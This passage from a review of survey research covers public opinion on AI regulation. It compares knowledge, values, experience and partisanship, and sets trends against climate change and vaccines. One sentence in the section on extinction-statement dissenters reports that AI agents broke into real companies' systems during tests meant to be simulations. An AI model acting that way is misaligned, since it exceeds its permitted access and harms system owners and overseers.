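| See AI as neither, against see it as an opportunity | −0.21 | ±0.14 |
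| All three AI quiz answers right, against fewer | +0.26 | ±0.09 |
| High education, against low | +0.66 | ±0.14 |
| High income, against low | +0.62 | ±0.13 |
| Aged 65 or over, against 18 to 34 | +0.60 | ±0.15 |
| High trust in technology firms, against low | +0.13 | ±0.16 |
| High trust in government, against low | +0.12 | ±0.15 |
| Left-wing, against centre | +0.09 | ±0.11 |
| Right-wing, against centre | −0.04 | ±0.13 |

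People's answers had a standard deviation of 1.63 points, so the 0.63 difference for perceived risk is moderate and the 0.26 difference for the quiz is small. The margins of error for trust and ideology all include zero. The model accounts for 15% of the variation in people's answers.

These results seem to support the deficit model, since people who knew more supported regulation and ideology hardly mattered, but the knowledge quiz was narrow. It asked people to identify an AI application (face recognition that unlocks a phone, from a list that included an electric pencil sharpener), a company known for developing AI (Anthropic, from a list that included the shipping firm Maersk) and a feared consequence of AI (deepfakes, from a list that included the reversal of the Earth's magnetic poles). About 23% of people got all three right, and the regression groups everyone else as low in knowledge,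 whether they got two right or none. The questions mostly measure whether people follow news about AI, not whether they use it or know how it works, and one of them is about a risk.

Education, income and age also made about as much difference as perceived risk did, even with the quiz score held constant. Better-educated people may know more about technology in ways that a three-question quiz doesn't measure, which would fit the deficit model. They may also just be more used to the idea that governments regulate industries. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this part of the analysis in advance and present it as exploratory.

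Perceived risk is itself a form of concern, so the regression shows that concern is associated with policy support, but not where the concern comes from. Distrust is one possible source. In the same survey, people who trusted technology companies were less likely to see AI as a risk (a correlation of −0.37), and so were people who trusted their government (−0.26). Distrust may make people worry, and worry may make them want rules. The regression can't rule this out because it holds worry constant, which would hide any effect of trust that works through worry.

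Of the attitudes whose correlations Lundgren and Tallberg report, internationalism correlated most strongly with support for regulation (0.23, against 0.11 for perceived risk). Internationalism here means willingness to work with other countries on global problems at some cost to national sovereignty. It is a value rather than a piece of knowledge, and they left it out of the regression. However, the question about internationalism came straight after the one about regulation and used the same agree-or-disagree scale. Some people agree with most survey statements, which would produce a correlation like this even if they held neither view very firmly.

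The result on ideology doesn't settle the question for Americans. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three economic questions, about income equality, public ownership and whether governments should provide for people, and they didn't use party. They also estimated one effect for all seven countries together, so a left-right divide in the United States could disappear in that estimate if the other six countries had none or had the opposite one. For the United States alone, they report only the average of 5.40, which was 0.29 points below that of otherwise similar British people, and the results of an experiment on which kinds of rules people prefer.

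### Whether to regulate, and who should do it

In that conjoint experiment, people chose between hypothetical proposals whose features the researchers varied at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. A proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would be national or international. Because of the randomization, if people chose proposals with a certain feature more often, that feature must have made the proposals more attractive.

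Across the seven countries, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. Having government write the rules and giving them an international scope each added about 3 points. Among Americans, a safety aim added 17 points and having government rather than firms write the rules added 3, but they had no preference between national and international rules. In China, a safety aim added only about 1 point.

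Left-wing and right-wing people made much the same choices, and people who saw AI as a risk favoured safety more strongly. People who did well on the quiz on AI were no keener on safety than anyone else, but they more strongly preferred that governments write the rules instead of technology firms.

Similarly, trust had no clear link with whether people thought AI needed regulation, but people who trusted their government were more drawn to government rules, and people who trusted technology companies were less so. An earlier American study by David and colleagues also found that people with more trust in technology corporations preferred to let them regulate themselves. But in Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2018 US survey, trust in the institutions that might manage AI did not predict support for developing it, according to the review *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European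 Union AI act*.

Broad majority support for regulation "in general" may therefore be more fragile than it looks. People who distrust Washington and people who distrust Silicon Valley can both agree that "AI requires regulation" because the statement doesn't specify a regulator. They may disagree about an actual bill, which has to specify one.

### Values as predictors

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) focused on values in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* They surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, about eighteen months before ChatGPT appeared. They measured individualism and egalitarianism with scales from Kahan's work, and added scales for general risk aversion and techno-scepticism, or distrust of new technology. They asked respondents whether AI would benefit them personally, whether it would benefit society, and whether they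 supported using it, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it.

They used a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together, in which values can affect support both directly and through the benefits people expect. To see what values contributed, they refitted the model without the paths from values to AI attitudes.

| Attitude to AI | Variation explained with values | Without values |
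|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 27% | 13% |
| It will benefit society | 26% | 11% |
| Support for using it | 47% | 46% |
| Support for careful management | 24% | 9% |
| Support for government regulation | 20% | 8% |

Values accounted for more than half of what the model could explain about management and regulation. Removing values hardly changed how well the model predicted support for using AI, because the benefits people expected predicted it nearly as well on their own.

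How strongly this supports the identity account depends on the scales. One statement on the techno-scepticism scale was "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". A person who agrees with that is unlikely to welcome AI, so the scale partly predicts people's opinion of one technology from their opinion of technology in general. The individualism scale has a milder form of the same problem.

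The direction of the effects also fits the theory poorly. On Kahan's account egalitarians should be wary of industry, but in 2021 they expected more benefit from AI and were more supportive of it, even of AI weapons. O'Shaughnessy and his co-authors suggest that respondents may have thought automated decisions would be fairer than those made by people in power. The comparison with Kahan's results is loose, because they measured the two scales separately and dropped his negatively worded statements, which had proved unreliable. Still, worldview predicted opinion but didn't divide people as it had in earlier disputes, so AI does not seem to have had a settled meaning for either camp yet.

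Support for regulation did vary with politics. Conservatives and older people expected less from AI and were less supportive of using it, but they were also less supportive of government regulation. City dwellers and people with higher incomes were more enthusiastic about AI and more supportive of regulating it.

This seems to contradict Lundgren and Tallberg, who found no effect of ideology four years later. The wording probably explains some of the difference. O'Shaughnessy's team asked whether AI should be "regulated by the government", which gives conservatives who dislike government a reason to object that they don't have when asked only whether AI requires regulation. The team also found that the public backed "careful management" more strongly than government regulation, which is consistent with this explanation. But the two surveys also differ in year and country, and nobody has asked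 the same people both questions in a way that would separate these causes.

The survey can't show whether values matter more than knowledge. Respondents reported how familiar they were with AI, but the main model doesn't include their answers.

### Using AI and liking it

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, did measure one kind of knowledge, experience. In a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults, they asked how often respondents used an AI writing tool such as ChatGPT, from never to daily. They also described eight possible developments, such as fake recordings in an election campaign, a robot recommending cancer treatment and kindergarten children making friends with robot kittens, and asked respondents to rate their worry about each from 1 to 7. The average was 4.45. Election fakes worried people most, and nearly 40% said they were extremely concerned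 about them.

People who used an AI tool were 0.26 points less concerned and 0.86 points more supportive of developing AI, also on a seven-point scale. Better-educated people were no more or less concerned, but were more supportive of development and more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks. Party made no detectable difference to concern or support.

Three attitudes predicted concern about AI. The first, labelled "trust in science", was measured by a single question on whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. People who gave more hopeful answers were less concerned. People were more concerned if they supported the precautionary principle, here the view that scientists should understand the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it. They were less concerned if they thought Silicon Valley should be free to innovate.

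The last two questions are about AI, so it is unsurprising that they predict opinions on AI. They also make the result on party harder to interpret. If Republicans were more inclined to leave Silicon Valley alone, holding that opinion constant would remove some of the difference between the parties. The question on science measures optimism about what science does for society, which differs from the trust in a particular institution that Wynne's sheep farmers had lost.

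Liking AI may also lead people to use it, since a person who finds chatbots sinister is less likely to open one every day.

Other research links familiarity with approval. Palm and colleagues cite German studies by Said and others in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and larger benefits. They also cite work by Horowitz and co-workers in which people with more knowledge and experience were more willing to accept self-driving cars and robot surgery, but not autonomous weapons. That exception suggests that people familiar with AI don't approve of every use of it.

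In what sounds like the opposite result, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2025 that, across several studies, people with lower AI literacy were more open to using AI. They didn't think AI was more capable or more ethical than other people did, and they weren't less afraid of its effects on humanity. But they were more likely to find it magical and to feel awe when it did things that seem to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. The difference shrank on tasks that don't seem to need those qualities.

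The two findings can both be right. Someone who has no idea how a chatbot works may be in awe of it and use it daily, and so count as highly experienced in Palm's survey and poorly informed in Tully's. Experience and understanding may even run in opposite directions for some people, so surveys will get different answers depending on which they treat as "knowledge of AI". If ignorance of AI goes with awe, that is awkward for the deficit model. Teaching people how AI works might make them less eager to use it, but it would not obviously make them more afraid, because the less literate were no less afraid than others to begin with.

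### Self-rated knowledge, party and general worry

Travis M.'s *Study Report*, written for the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans. They rated 16 concerns about AI, including scams, job losses, superintelligence and the possible suffering of AI systems, on a scale from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The median person's average rating was 2.63.

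Twelve characteristics, including age, education, income, political leaning and self-rated knowledge of AI, together explained 8% of the differences in people's overall concern. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were somewhat more concerned. Neither politics nor self-rated knowledge predicted overall concern. Travis M. also tested for a curved relationship, in which the least and most knowledgeable people would have similar levels of concern, and found no sign of one. But only one person claimed no knowledge and only ten called themselves experts, so the test had little data at either extreme.

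With a sample of 403 people, a correlation has to be about 0.10 to be distinguishable from zero. The difference between high and low quiz scorers in the seven-country survey is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.07, so Travis M. would probably have missed an effect of that size on concern.

The overall average also hides a political difference. Conservatives were less concerned than progressives about AI increasing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). On the other 14 subjects, including superintelligence and authoritarian surveillance, the correlation with political leaning did not exceed 0.15, the level Travis M. treated as worth reporting. We would expect this pattern if people carry over views from older arguments, since inequality and discrimination, unlike AI "slop", were political subjects long before chatbots. Travis M. concludes that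 AI has not become politicised "yet", though YouGov's 2026 poll found a wide party gap in concern.

People who worried about one of the 16 subjects tended to worry about the rest, with an average correlation of 0.48. The same pattern appears in a much larger dataset. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) applied latent class analysis to 5,255 American adults' answers to an August 2024 Pew survey. This method groups people by their pattern of answers instead of estimating the average effect of each characteristic. Six of the nine questions were about particular worries, such as impersonation, inaccurate information and lost jobs. The other three asked whether people were excited or concerned, whether they trusted AI with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough.

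| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 43% | Very concerned about all six risks; about two-thirds distrust AI with important decisions and want more regulation |
| Extreme Alarm | 29% | The highest levels of concern |
| Moderate Skeptics | 18% | Somewhat concerned; 44% want more regulation and 35% are unsure |
| AI Ambivalent | 11% | Widely spread answers; 44% more excited than concerned |

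The groups differ much more in how much they worry than in what they worry about. People in the more alarmed groups also thought speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel were worse problems where they lived. Rafe and colleagues take this as support for the cultural theory of risk, since it suggests that a person's fears are related. But Douglas and Wildavsky expected people to be selective about which dangers they fear. Someone alarmed by chatbots, cannabis and cyclists' safety alike seems more likely to have an anxious temperament or a tendency to choose the strongest answer on a survey. Either explanation would also be a problem for the deficit model, because neither has much to do with knowledge of the facts.

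In these data, people's worries about AI were only weakly associated with their views on regulation. The six worries were fairly closely related to one another, with associations between 0.33 and 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their associations with views on regulation were between 0.09 and 0.17. A person's level of worry therefore gives only a rough idea of whether they think the government has done enough, and the factors that explain worry may not explain views on regulation. None of the nine questions measured what people knew.

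### Experts and the public

AI experts are more hopeful about AI than the public, so if the deficit model holds for AI, better-informed people should be more hopeful too. Pew's 2025 comparison of the two groups drew on the same August 2024 survey and on more than 1,000 AI experts who had been authors or speakers at AI conferences. The news report *Most Americans don’t trust AI — or the people in charge of it* says that about three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Pew also found that 56% of experts but 17% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

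Similar shares of the public (58%) and the experts (56%) worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found the same combination in 2021, when they gave their survey to 425 master's students who had just finished an AI course at Georgia Tech. Most already worked in computing, though only 12% worked directly in AI. On a five-point scale, the students scored 1.17 points higher than the public on support for using AI and 0.82 points higher on the belief that it would benefit society. They were slightly more in favour of careful management, and differed from the public by 0.02 points on government regulation.

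Going by these figures, a course that gave every American an expert's knowledge and opinions would make people much more hopeful about AI but leave support for regulating it about where it is. That result would disappoint both campaigners who hope education will raise concern and companies that hope it will reduce the demand for rules.

Knowledge may not be what makes experts different, however. The Georgia Tech students were 81% male, against 49% of the public sample, and they were younger, richer, more liberal, less individualistic and less sceptical of technology. Nearly all of those traits were also associated with support for AI among the public. O'Shaughnessy and his co-authors think these traits may explain more of the gap than professional self-interest does. They point out that the students were slightly less likely than the public to think AI recommendation systems benefit society,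 although these systems make the industry a great deal of money. Pew's experts were also divided by gender, as the public is, with 63% of men and 36% of women expecting AI to be good for the country.

The students did differ from ordinary Americans in how much they distinguished between uses of AI. The public gave similar answers whether the question was about medicine or weapons. The students overwhelmingly supported AI in medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and automated labour, but were wary of it in weapons, predictive policing and recommendation systems. They were also much more likely than the public to want government regulation of AI in weapons and policing. Knowing more seems to have made their opinions more specific. Most surveys would miss this because they ask about AI as a whole.

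The newer seven-country survey, which had no expert sample, shows a hint of the same pattern. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker, and its preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. Privileged people aren't AI experts, but they share some of the experts' optimism about the technology and comfort with public regulation. They also have more reason to expect to benefit from both.

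### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

Not all experts are hopeful about AI. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That year Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a large sample of American adults whether they agreed with the statement, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. The organisation then examined the reasons the dissenters had given in their own words.

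The most common reason, which about a third of them gave, was that other problems mattered more. Climate change came up often, especially among younger people. Nearly a quarter rejected the idea that AI could cause extinction, though some of these accepted that it might do other harm. Others said that AI was not a threat yet. Under a tenth said that humans would stay in control, and under a tenth said that AI was not advanced or independent enough to do damage.

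The last of these reasons is the easiest to attribute to missing information, and it has held up the worst over time. In 2023, someone could see a chatbot write limericks and conclude that the danger was fanciful. Since then, AI agents have broken into real companies' systems during tests that were meant to be simulations. People who dissented for this reason might well have changed their minds on learning of these break-ins.

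The people who put climate change first may not have lacked any information about AI. The statement was about priorities, so they ranked AI against something else they cared about. Young people who name the climate may also be expressing a loyalty, because it is the cause of their generation and, in the United States, of one party. But a ranking can also depend on a factual belief. A person who thinks AI has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone will rank it below climate change for reasons that have nothing to do with values, and would move it up if she came to think the chance was one in twenty. The written answers don't show which kind of reason people had. They do suggest that most dissenters in 2023 had heard the claim, understood it well enough to answer it, and either doubted it or thought it could wait.

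### Sorting the results by outcome and kind of knowledge

The table lists the results on AI knowledge by what each team measured.

| Kind of AI knowledge | Outcome | People with more of it were | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, three-question quiz | Whether AI requires regulation | More supportive | Lundgren and Tallberg |
| Awareness, three-question quiz | Preference for safety over innovation | No different | Lundgren and Tallberg |
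| Understanding, completed AI course | Government regulation | No different | O’Shaughnessy and colleagues |
| Experience, self-reported use | Concern about eight developments | Less concerned | Palm and colleagues |
| Unspecified, self-rating | Concern about 16 risks | No different | Travis M. |
| Experience, self-reported use | Support for developing AI | More supportive | Palm and colleagues |
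| Understanding, completed AI course | Support for using AI | More supportive | O’Shaughnessy and colleagues |
| AI literacy | Openness to using AI | Less open | Tully and colleagues |

Most of the conflict goes away. In each of these studies, people with more knowledge were either more in favour of regulation or no different. People who used AI were less worried about it, while self-rated knowledge made no difference to worry. That could be because self-ratings combine experience, which lowers worry, with awareness, which raises it, or because self-ratings measure very little. Travis M.'s survey can't distinguish these explanations.

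The disagreement over enthusiasm for AI is harder to resolve. The Georgia Tech students had chosen to study AI, and Palm's users had chosen to use it, so both groups probably liked it beforehand. Tully's result may therefore be a better guide to how understanding AI affects people who haven't chosen to study or use it. But she measured readiness to use AI products, and a person can decline to use a chatbot and still think AI will be good for medicine.

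None of these studies tested whether people who knew the arguments about the most serious risks were more concerned than people who didn't. The deepfakes question in the seven-country quiz comes closest. Surveys therefore give the deficit model a little support on regulation but have hardly tested it on extinction, the subject on which campaigners most often say the public doesn't know enough.

The regressions also lack the product term from the formula for testing predictors, which lets the effect of knowledge differ between groups. If knowledge of AI raised concern among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans, Travis M.'s regression and most of the others would have shown no effect of knowledge.

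## Polls over time: how party gaps opened on climate and vaccines, and what is happening on AI

Almost all the AI surveys described so far questioned people only once. A single survey can show that Democrats worry more than Republicans, but not whether this is the start of a lasting division or a reaction to whoever is president. On climate change and vaccines, American pollsters asked similar questions for years, starting before the parties were far apart, so their polls show how those divisions began.

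### How the parties divided over climate change

Republicans and Democrats once held similar views on climate change. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, ran for president in 1988 promising to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries. In a Gallup poll that year, just under half of Republicans and just under half of Democrats said the effects of global warming had already begun.

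By 2001 Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say yes. The gap was about 35 points in 2008, about 40 in 2010 and more than 50 in 2021, when roughly eight in ten Democrats and three in ten Republicans said yes. Over the same years the evidence for warming grew stronger and news about it became far more common. Under the deficit model, both parties should have moved towards scientists' view, but only Democrats did.

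The party gap on climate was already growing in the autumn of 1997, when Bill Clinton's Democratic administration was campaigning for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and the news covered the subject heavily. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and his colleagues surveyed one national sample just before the campaign and another just after it. Average opinion hardly moved, but strong Democrats' lead over strong Republicans in believing that warming was happening grew from about 5 points to about 18, mostly because more strong Democrats had come to believe it.

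### Did leaders move voters?

The usual explanation is that party leaders divided first and voters followed. Politicians of one party take up an issue, those of the other party resist, and journalists cover the issue by quoting politicians. People who follow politics closely learn their party's position and adopt it, and everyone else picks it up later from friends and broadcasters. Voters can also take their cue from the other party. A Republican who hears Al Gore, Clinton's vice-president, call for action on warming can conclude that it is a Democratic project before any Republican politician has spoken about it.

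In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue that opposing cues of this kind mattered a great deal. They compared how often politicians appeared in American news about climate change with polls over time. Democratic politicians appeared often and consistently treated warming as a serious problem, while Republican politicians gave fewer and less consistent signals. Republican voters became more sceptical after Democratic messages became more common, which Merkley and Stecula interpret as a backlash.

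Michael Tesler's *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2018) found that the conservatives who followed politics most closely were the most sceptical about climate change, as we would expect if they got their scepticism from politicians and broadcasters. Conservatives' doubts about evolution did not follow this pattern and had more to do with religion. The climate finding fits Drummond and Fischhoff's suggestion that educated people are more divided because they know their party's position better.

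The sociologists Jason Carmichael and Robert Brulle found that Americans' concern about climate change between 2001 and 2013 rose and fell with the amount of news coverage, which depended heavily on what politicians were doing. In an earlier paper with J. Craig Jenkins, they had found that efforts to publicise the science had only a minor effect on concern. In a later study of each party separately, Republicans appeared to reject climate messages from liberal media.

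These studies show that the public divided at about the same time as politicians and news coverage, as we would expect if people were following party cues. They are weaker evidence that politicians caused the division, because politicians also follow voters and donors. Polls that survey different people each time can also show a widening gap when nobody has changed their mind about the climate. In a made-up example, half of 50 Democrats and half of 50 Republicans believe in warming. If 10 Republicans who believe in it and 10 Democrats who don't switch parties over another issue, such as abortion, the believers now make up 35 of the 50 Democrats (70%) and 15 of the 50 Republicans (30%). The gap has grown from 0 to 40 points, although the same 50 people believe in warming as before.

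Many Americans changed parties in those decades, which probably explains some of the climate gap. Party switching can't explain the change Krosnick found, though, because few strong partisans switch sides within a few months. Experiments that randomise what people hear about their leaders' positions have shown that these cues can move opinion, but it is much less certain how much of the 50-point gap they account for.

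### A faster split over vaccines

Before COVID-19, the parties differed little on childhood vaccines. In 2019, 86% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that schools should require the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. By 2023, support had fallen to 57% among Republicans but was almost unchanged among Democrats, at 85%, so the gap had grown from 7 points to 28.

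Nothing had happened to the measles vaccine to justify the change, but Republicans had spent the pandemic arguing about a different vaccine and about who could compel people to take it. Pew also found that 88% of Americans thought the benefits of the measles vaccine outweighed the risks, the same share as before the pandemic, even though policy support had changed sharply. The Republicans who moved may have been objecting to government compulsion more than to the vaccine itself. But Gallup's polls also found a drop in the share of Republicans who called it extremely or very important to vaccinate children, from about eight in ten in 2019 to about half in 2024, while Democrats stayed above 90%.

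Opinion on the COVID-19 vaccine split faster. In May 2020, before a vaccine existed, 79% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans told Pew they would probably or definitely get one. By February 2021, 83% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans had been vaccinated or planned to be. Republicans had less reason than Democrats to distrust the vaccine's origins, since Donald Trump's administration had paid for much of its development. But he lost the 2020 election, and by the time most adults could get a dose, a Democratic president was urging them to get one.

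One field experiment supports the claim that leaders' signals affected behaviour. In 2021 Bradley Larsen and colleagues bought online advertisements in about a thousand randomly chosen American counties with low vaccination rates, using a Fox News clip about Trump recommending the vaccine. They estimated that the advertisements led to roughly 100 extra vaccinations per county. That is a small number for a county, but it came from one short advertisement after a year of national argument about the subject. The experiment also shows that a party leader's signal can bring partisans back towards scientists' view.

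### The parties trade places on AI

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). The share reached 52% in summer 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Pew's 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. When Pew dropped that description in 2022, the share barely changed (to 38%), so the new wording probably doesn't explain the later rise.

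Average concern about AI has been steady since 2023, but there have been large changes within the parties. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) puts Republicans about 15 points ahead of Democrats on concern in both 2021 and 2023. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The share of Republicans fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%. The near-tie in 2025 therefore looks more like two trends crossing than a sign that AI is an unusually non-partisan subject.

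Pew repeated the question in June 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) breaks the results down by age. The largest change was among adults under 30, 55% of whom were more concerned than excited, up from 47% a year earlier. Other pollsters split their 2026 results by party, and nearly all found Democrats more worried.

Even when the parties were equally concerned about AI, they disagreed about whom to trust to regulate it. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats were more likely to trust the EU than their own country. Majorities of both parties distrusted China.

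### Does the gap follow the White House?

Trump returned to office in January 2025, so Democrats may have become more suspicious of a government they oppose. If that is the whole explanation, the parties should have swapped positions on questions about the government when the presidency changed hands, and their answers to questions unrelated to the government should not have changed. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) compared Pew's surveys from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with one from February 2026. The table adds the question on concern from Pew's earlier analysis.

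| Answer | Under Biden: Democrats / Republicans | Under Trump: Democrats / Republicans | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% / 70% (2024) | 74% / 61% (2026) | 29 points |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 46% / 59% (2023) | 51% / 50% (2025) | 14 points |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | 59% / 60% (2024) | 65% / 53% (2026) | 13 points |

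The last column shows how far the parties moved relative to each other. On the question about the government, Republicans went from 16 points more doubtful than Democrats to 13 points less doubtful, as the White House explanation predicts. The other two questions don't mention the government, but the swings on them are still about half as large.

The companies' reputations changed in a similar way. Each year the polling company Harris and the news outlet Axios rate the 100 most visible brands in America. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also scored higher among Republicans. Anthropic, which entered the rankings in 2026, had a gap of just 1 point. Earlier that year Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, because the company refused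 to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The order may have made Republicans less keen on Anthropic, but one company with no earlier score isn't enough to show that it did.

The results suggest that people were responding to more than who the regulator was. Trump has promoted AI, and several of its best-known executives have appeared beside him, so approving of AI may have come to feel a little more Republican, which would be a party cue about the technology itself. The timing fits this explanation only loosely. Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, all under a Democratic president, and the party figures above don't show whether Republican concern began falling before or after the 2024 election. Many other things also changed in those years, including how many people used chatbots.

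Republican voters have not followed Trump very far on AI policy. He opposes slowing AI down, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), but 54% of Republicans think it is developing too quickly. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 40% of Republicans approved of his handling of AI policy, 18% disapproved, and 42% weren't sure. When asked to choose between safety and innovation, 73% of Republicans put safety first, compared with 80% of Democrats.

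The climate gap, by contrast, widened while a Republican, George W. Bush, was president, and it has never changed direction, whoever was in office. The AI gap has changed direction at least once, on government, and had closed on concern by mid-2025, as one would expect if opinions on AI are not yet a fixed part of party identity. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028 and Republicans become the more doubtful party again, the explanation that the gap depends on who holds the White House will look strong. If the gap stays where it is, opinion on AI will have begun to resemble opinion on climate change.

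### What the parties disagree about

The size of the party gap in 2026 depended heavily on the question. The table combines polls on different aspects of AI, including the two waves of a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports the first wave, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports both.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Poll |
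|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% | 68 | *Trump and AI* |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% | 29 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| AI will be bad for the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 78% | 61% | 17 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
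| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 59% | 52% | 7 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI will be good for medical research | 57% | 57% | 0 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The parties differ most about the president and next most about what the government has done. They also differ on the environment, as they did long before AI, and Democrats are presumably applying an old opinion to a new subject. Privacy has no such history of dividing the parties, and there is no gap on medical research.

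The parties agreed on more when the AP-NORC Center asked, in its September poll, what the government should prioritise. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both, and on promoting innovation. Minimising environmental harm mattered more to Democrats, while growing the economy and competing with countries such as China mattered more to Republicans.

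Jobs therefore appear in both lists. Republicans are less likely than Democrats to expect AI to destroy jobs, but they are about as likely to want the government to protect workers, since people can support protection against losses they don't expect. On China, the parties have similar expectations but disagree on how much the contest should matter. In Annenberg's spring wave, 47% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on US competition with China. In a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 43% of all Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important.

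### How wording creates a gap

Some of these gaps come from how the question is worded. In an experiment published in 2011, Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked Americans, at random, either whether "global warming" was happening or whether "climate change" was. Among Republicans, 44% said global warming was happening and 60% said climate change was. About 87% of Democrats said yes to either question. Asking about "climate change" instead of "global warming" reduced the party gap from 43 points to about 26.

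Nobody appears to have run such a test across the main AI questions, but several polls come close. In its spring wave, Annenberg asked the same people two questions about regulating AI. One asked whether the government had done too little, and 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 24 points. The other asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, and 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 65 points. That was still the smallest gap among the eight policy areas Annenberg covered. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI also drew the most "about the same" answers, from 22% of each party.

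Polls about which party would handle AI better give different winners depending on the alternatives.

- In April Fox News (2026) reported 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans among registered voters, which left almost nobody undecided.
- In September Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gave the Democrats a 42% to 29% lead, while 13% volunteered that there was no difference and 16% gave no opinion.
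- In the AP-NORC poll, which ran from 24 to 28 September, the Democrats led by only 23% to 21%, and 39% trusted neither party.
- A New York Times/Siena poll, also published in September, had the Republicans slightly ahead, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.

In an NBC News poll in March, a third of registered voters also thought both parties inadequate on AI, and another 24% saw little difference between them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Polls that don't accept "neither" as an answer make AI look like an ordinary partisan issue, because when people can choose it, a large share do, and the rest show only slight preferences between the parties.

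The size of the party gap also depends on whether only the strongest answers are counted. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, a 21-point gap. Including people who were "somewhat concerned" raises the figures to 89% and 78% and narrows the gap to 11 points. YouGov's 24-point gap is likewise for the strongest answer, that the risks are "very serious." Many Republicans are worried, but a little less so than Democrats.

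Mentioning China seems to lower support for caution less than one might expect. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were less cautious than Democrats, but most still chose caution. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) likewise found that most voters would accept stricter rules even if China took the lead, with a clear difference between the parties. Mentioning a rival country gives Republicans a reason to oppose rules that is missing when a question asks only about regulation.

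Agreement is broadest when questions mention no party, president or rival. In a YouGov (2026) survey taken around the start of April, 75% of adult citizens said AI should be more regulated and 4% said it should be less regulated.

### Four months in the same people's opinions

Annenberg's survey is especially useful because it questioned mostly the same people twice, in February to March and June to July 2026. Of the 1,330 respondents in the first wave and 1,320 in the second, 1,241 took part in both. Annenberg also assigned people to parties based on their answers to an earlier survey, so people switching parties between waves could not widen a gap.

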